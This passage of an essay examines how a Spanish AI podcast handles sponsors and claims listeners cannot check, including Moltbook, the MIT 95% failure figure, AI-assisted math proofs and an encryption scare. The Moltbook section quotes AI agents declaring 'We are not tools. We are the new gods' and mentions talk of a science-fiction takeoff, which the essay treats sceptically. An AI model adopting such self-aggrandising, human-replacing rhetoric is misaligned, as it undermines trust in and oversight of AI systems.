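Magnific's sponsorship is harder to disregard, because the company sells the kind of product the hosts review. Freepik, an image company based in Málaga, bought a smaller firm called Magnific in 2024. Ground News' *Freepik Becomes Magnific and Joaquín Cuenca Launches a Warning* reports that Freepik then took Magnific's name, after 16 years under its own. Magnific sponsored the 30 April episode, and the hosts said so on air. It also sponsored the 15 October episode, whose notes invited listeners to try Magnific One, an image model "with built-in art direction".

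In the April segment, Zavia used Magnific to make the video for the episode's closing song. He started with a picture of Sam Altman playing a chair like a flute, put the face of Anthropic's chief executive on a woman in the background, and turned the result into a storyboard and then into clips. The lyrics came from Gemini and the tune from Suno, a music generator. Zavia was actually using the product, but the sponsor had paid for the segment. Everything worked, nobody compared Magnific with a competitor, and the harshest criticism was Ortiz's score of five out of ten for its employees' old nickname, "freepickers". A week earlier, by contrast, Ortiz had told listeners where OpenAI's image model fell short of Flux and Midjourney.

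Later in that episode, Ortiz told Zavia about the jokes over Codex, whose instructions forbade it to mention goblins and gremlins. Judging by the order of the conversation, it must be Zavia who replied that he had missed those memes because he'd been caught up in the launch of Magnific. That suggests a closer connection to the company than selling it an advertisement. It doesn't establish what he did for Magnific or whether it paid him, and when he described his work as marketing and communication a week later, he didn't name an employer. If he did work on the launch, a sponsor's label gives listeners only part of what they would want to know about his opinion of Magnific.

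It isn't clear whether Freepik was already paying in 2025, when the hosts interviewed its chief executive, Cuenca, and gave the second version of Magnific that vulgar compliment in a title. Both companies are local and successful, which could explain the hosts' warmth even if no money was involved.

NVIDIA's sponsorship of the segment on running AI at home is more straightforward, because the hosts present it as sponsored. They have made fun of the company in other episodes. In the Genie 3 episode they discussed the complaint that OpenAI would spend NVIDIA's investment on NVIDIA's own chips and, according to Video Highlight, compared the two firms' chief executives to a couple about to break up. In May they joked that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had given Musk a supercomputer in 2016 on the principle that the first dose is free. Those episodes may have come before the sponsorship,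 so they can't show whether it has made the hosts gentler.

The advice in the December segment wasn't especially tied to the sponsor, NVIDIA. LM Studio and the Qwen models, which the hosts used to set up their agents, also run on Apple computers. But NVIDIA still gains when people think it's a good idea to run models at home, because many of them would buy its graphics cards to do it.

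## How do they treat company claims that listeners cannot test?

Listeners can check what Ortiz says about an image model by asking the model for a picture. They have no similar way to check whether a company's next model is too dangerous to release or whether a 250,000-page proof is correct, so they have to judge such claims by who is making them and who else has looked into them.

### Musk, Altman and the portals

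Zavia opened the episode of 7 May 2026 by greeting the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. He said they had to decide which of the two men was the bigger "vendehúmos" (seller of hype), a harder question than any jury should face. The case was about whether Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had cheated Musk by turning the non-profit he gave money to into a company worth some 850 billion dollars. The hosts mostly enjoyed the gossip, but some of it was good evidence. According to Monos Estocásticos, the court heard extracts from Brockman's diary in which he saw a chance to make a billion dollars and also wrote that it would be wrong to steal the non-profit.

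In April, Ortiz went through Musk's timetable for Grok: version 4.4 would be gigantic, 4.5 would be even bigger and arrive at the end of May, and Grok 5 would be AGI. Ortiz compared Musk to the lead in a television series who gets less screen time each episode as the minor characters take over. He invited Zavia to defend his former idol, but Zavia replied that nearly everyone now saw Musk as a caricature. In late September, the hosts were covering Grok 4.7.

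A stranger claim came up in the same April episode. In a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, an unnamed former OpenAI executive described building "portals" through which people were genuinely summoning aliens, with portals in the United States and China and now one in the Middle East. In StationLM's transcript, Ortiz suggests to Zavia that either this was a metaphor, in the spirit of Andrej Karpathy's remarks about AI as an alien kind of intelligence, or the man meant it literally, perhaps because of San Francisco's taste for hallucinogens. Zavia wouldn't rule out the literal reading. He said that as a teenager he would have ridiculed the idea, but he would also have said that AI was never coming, and people raised on science fiction had since built it. He added that perhaps OpenAI had run out of human training data and wanted the Martians'.

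The list of locations suggests that the executive was speaking metaphorically. Companies were building giant data centres in all three places, and OpenAI had announced one in Abu Dhabi in 2025. He was also warning people rather than selling to them, since he called the project the most reckless thing anyone had done. Zavia was joking, but people also make his argument seriously, and it's a bad one. If being wrong about AI once meant we could never again dismiss a strange idea, we would have to take the Martians seriously too. Ortiz made a better point about the article. He accepted that the testimonies were real, but thought the genre consisted of collecting the worst things a man's enemies could say about him.

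The hosts also discussed an interview in which Altman answered a question about Anthropic's unreleased Mythos, though they admitted they had seen only clips because the full version was behind a paywall. Altman said the best way to keep the power of AI in very few hands was to frighten people, then conceded that some tools are a problem if everyone gets them on the first day. The host telling the story, probably Ortiz, called this a very Altman answer, "yes, but no; no, but yes".

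In the week that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Altman accused a competitor of using fear as a sales tactic. The host didn't adopt that accusation. He thought Mythos had shown that such models really could threaten existing computer systems, and he expected biological weapons to be the next worry.

By October, the warnings were coming from Altman. The full title of monos estocásticos' *Nada es seguro por culpa de la IA* translates as "Nothing is safe because of AI. So says someone who makes and sells AI", and the subtitle mentions Altman's "bugpocalypse". It's fair to point out his commercial interest, but he could still be right. About three weeks later, security researchers used AI to find a critical flaw in Java, one of the most widely used programming languages. According to *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* (Tangermann, 2026), companies caused widespread outages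 as they rushed to patch their systems.

The hosts sometimes doubt different people. Ortiz likes NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, partly because Huang expects gradual change and no jobs apocalypse, and finds him more seasoned than the usual young AI executive. Zavia objected to Huang's claim that Google's rival chips had succeeded only because Google had invested in Anthropic, which then had to use them. He suspected that Huang was playing to his audience and was more worried about Google than he admitted. Zavia had good reason to be suspicious, because Google also trains its own Gemini models on those chips.

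### Moltbook and the 95% figure

In February the hosts questioned a wave of excitement about AI and, later in the same episode, one of the sceptics' favourite statistics.

Moltbook is a Reddit-like social network where only AI agents are supposed to post. It opened in January 2026 and soon claimed more than 1.5 million agents. They founded a religion called Crustafarianism and discussed the end of the age of humans. One post quoted in *Inside the New Social Media Platform for AI Agents* (2026) read, "We are not tools. We are the new gods." Karpathy thought Moltbook was close to a science-fiction takeoff, the moment when AI begins to improve beyond human control.

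The hosts called their chapter "Moltbook no nos ha impresionado (tanto)", or "Moltbook hasn't impressed us (that much)". According to Video Highlight, they argued that a model trained on huge amounts of Reddit will sound like Reddit when put in a forum. An owner who wants attention can also tell an agent to post something outrageous. Readers therefore can't tell whether the agents came up with a revolution or a private language by themselves. The hosts treated two viral stories, about bots forming a union and a bot with doubts about its relationship with another bot, as comedy.

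They were right to be careful. The newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast co-hosted by Emily Bender of the "stochastic parrots" paper, pointed out that one person could register many agents and that humans could post as agents. The security firm Wiz, which found Moltbook's database exposed, counted about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million accounts, an average of nearly 90 agents each. Fortune (2026) compared the hysteria to a panic in 2017, when newspapers reported that Facebook's chatbots had invented a secret language. The bots had drifted from ordinary English because Facebook's researchers had not rewarded them for sticking to it.

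The "(tanto)" in the title allows for one idea that did interest the hosts. Agents can follow text files that explain how to use a tool, so an agent that solves a problem could post the instructions for others. Clark (2026), in *Into the mist*, also took Moltbook seriously, as an early look at an internet full of agents talking to one another. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, but this idea doesn't depend on whether any agent believes it is a god.

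The hosts said the claim that 95% of companies' AI projects fail came from an informal survey with little scientific rigour, and that people had sensationalised it. They also complained that people see only triumph or collapse for AI, much as they did in the "wall" debate of 2024.

The 95% figure comes from *State of AI in Business 2025*, a report by MIT's NANDA group. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 managers at conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. The figure refers to AI tools built for a particular task. Out of every 100 companies, about 60 had looked into such a tool, 20 had run a pilot, and 5 had put one into use with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

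The 95 "failures" therefore include 80 companies that never ran a pilot. Of the 20 that did, 5 (a quarter) succeeded. Wiblin (2026) made this point in a podcast episode about the report, and added that the researchers had set an extremely high bar for success within six months. Staff at the surveyed companies were also using tools like ChatGPT widely, which few people would call a failure. Yet Lam and Ispas said in the subtitle of their episode *The Surprising Truth About AI Investments!* that 95% of pilots had failed.

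Wiblin also noted that everyone who wrote the report was developing or selling the kind of agent technology they recommended as the remedy. Sceptics had been quoting what was partly a sales document. A 75% failure rate among pilots is still high, though the sample was too small and informal to establish that rate for companies in general.

### "P = NP?"

On 8 October the hosts of monos estocásticos published *OpenAI resuelve 372 problemas matemáticos* ("OpenAI solves 372 mathematical problems"), with a subtitle calling it a historic day for mathematics. A count gives little idea of importance, but "historic" was reasonable because the release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002. The proof, which the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described in "The Mathocalypse", implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the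 standard approximations is as hard as solving the problems exactly.

The hosts did less well three weeks later with episode 5×10, the one about the man who sells AI. It also appeared as monos estocásticos' *¿P = NP?*, a title that continues, in translation, "OpenAI's AI knocks down the exponential time hypothesis and convinces us to take up smoking". The smoking refers to researchers who smoke and have faith in AGI. The *¿P = NP?* version is eleven minutes longer, and its notes add an item on the hypothesis, described as "algorithmic complexity for all audiences". It isn't clear which came first, or why there are two.

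P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. The usual test case is 3-SAT, in which the computer has to find values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. If P = NP, some method can solve 3-SAT in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

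Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis in 1999, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. They supposed that any method for 3-SAT must take at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero.

A method could refute the exponential time hypothesis and still be too slow to be practical. One that took 2^√n steps would refute it, because the exponent grows more slowly than n, but 10,000 variables would still require 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. A method that took n² steps would need only 100 million. So if P = NP, the hypothesis is false, but it can be false even if P ≠ NP.

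The refutation was real. Самойлова (2026) reported in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* that OpenAI and Anthropic reached it independently. It removes an assumption on which computer scientists had based many other results about how hard problems are, but it won't speed up anyone's software. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's algorithm is faster than trying every combination only when there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

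The hosts were therefore right to write that OpenAI had knocked down the hypothesis, although they left Anthropic out of the title. In the notes they wrote more cautiously that OpenAI "dice tumbar" it ("says it has knocked it down"). But the question that opens the title wrongly suggests that the result had settled P versus NP, or nearly had. The hosts evidently knew the difference, because in December they devoted a chapter to what would follow if P were equal to NP. They had also complained in February about people who sensationalised a survey, yet their title sensationalised this theorem in much the same way.

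### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. A formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number. For a million, it gives about 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000.

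Alpöge published a four-page note and millions of lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The full argument runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. No human will read it all, but Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. People then need to check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no extra assumptions, which is a far shorter job. A listener in Málaga can't do this, but many mathematicians can, so the proof is a much better kind of claim than a warning about an unreleased model.

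Six days later, the hosts titled their episode "An AI proves the Riemann hypothesis". In their chapter list, they more exactly credited the proof to a mathematician at Anthropic using Claude. Zavia told listeners he regretted not finding a moment to bring up the proof at his gym's Christmas dinner, which was held around the time of the announcement.

### Has AI broken encryption?

The encryption story began as a rumour, circulating over the last weekend of November, that an AI company had cracked RSA-2048, which protects much of the internet. Musk posted that he had heard this from a "few people". The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* also describes vague posts by employees of AI companies and researchers who claimed to have seen the findings. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15%.

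Before getting to the news, the hosts explained RSA, a form of public-key cryptography. The owner of a key multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone can use the published number to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the two primes. If the primes are 61 and 53, the published number is 3,233, and a patient person could work out the primes from that. RSA-2048 uses a 617-digit number, which no known method can factor in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

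A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, so engineers have begun to replace it with "post-quantum" methods. Many of these are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking them involves solving problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in 500 dimensions.

Anthropic's papers were about those newer methods, not RSA. CBS News' *Anthropic says unreleased Claude models found theoretical way to crack internet encryption* (2026) describes how the models found a theoretical way to attack the mathematics behind them. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, reported an engineer's objection that nobody could test the weaknesses without a quantum computer far beyond any that exists, and the article's own summary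 was "a total nothing burger".

Constantin (2026), in *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*, cites both Kobeissi's favourable verdict and the MIT cryptographer Yael Tauman Kalai, who says the work won't threaten today's encryption. They can both be right. Browsers and messaging apps are already adopting lattice methods to protect data that has to stay secret for decades, so even a theoretical weakness matters to the people choosing the standards, though not to someone checking a bank balance this week.

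The hosts came to much the same conclusion on 3 December, in a chapter on "why there is no reason to panic". They had the benefit of recording after the papers came out. They also explained the cryptography, which helped because a listener who knows that RSA and lattices depend on different problems can see why the rumour was wrong. In the title, they credited Claude with a "key cryptographic advance", which is accurate. They declared the encryption broken only in the closing song.
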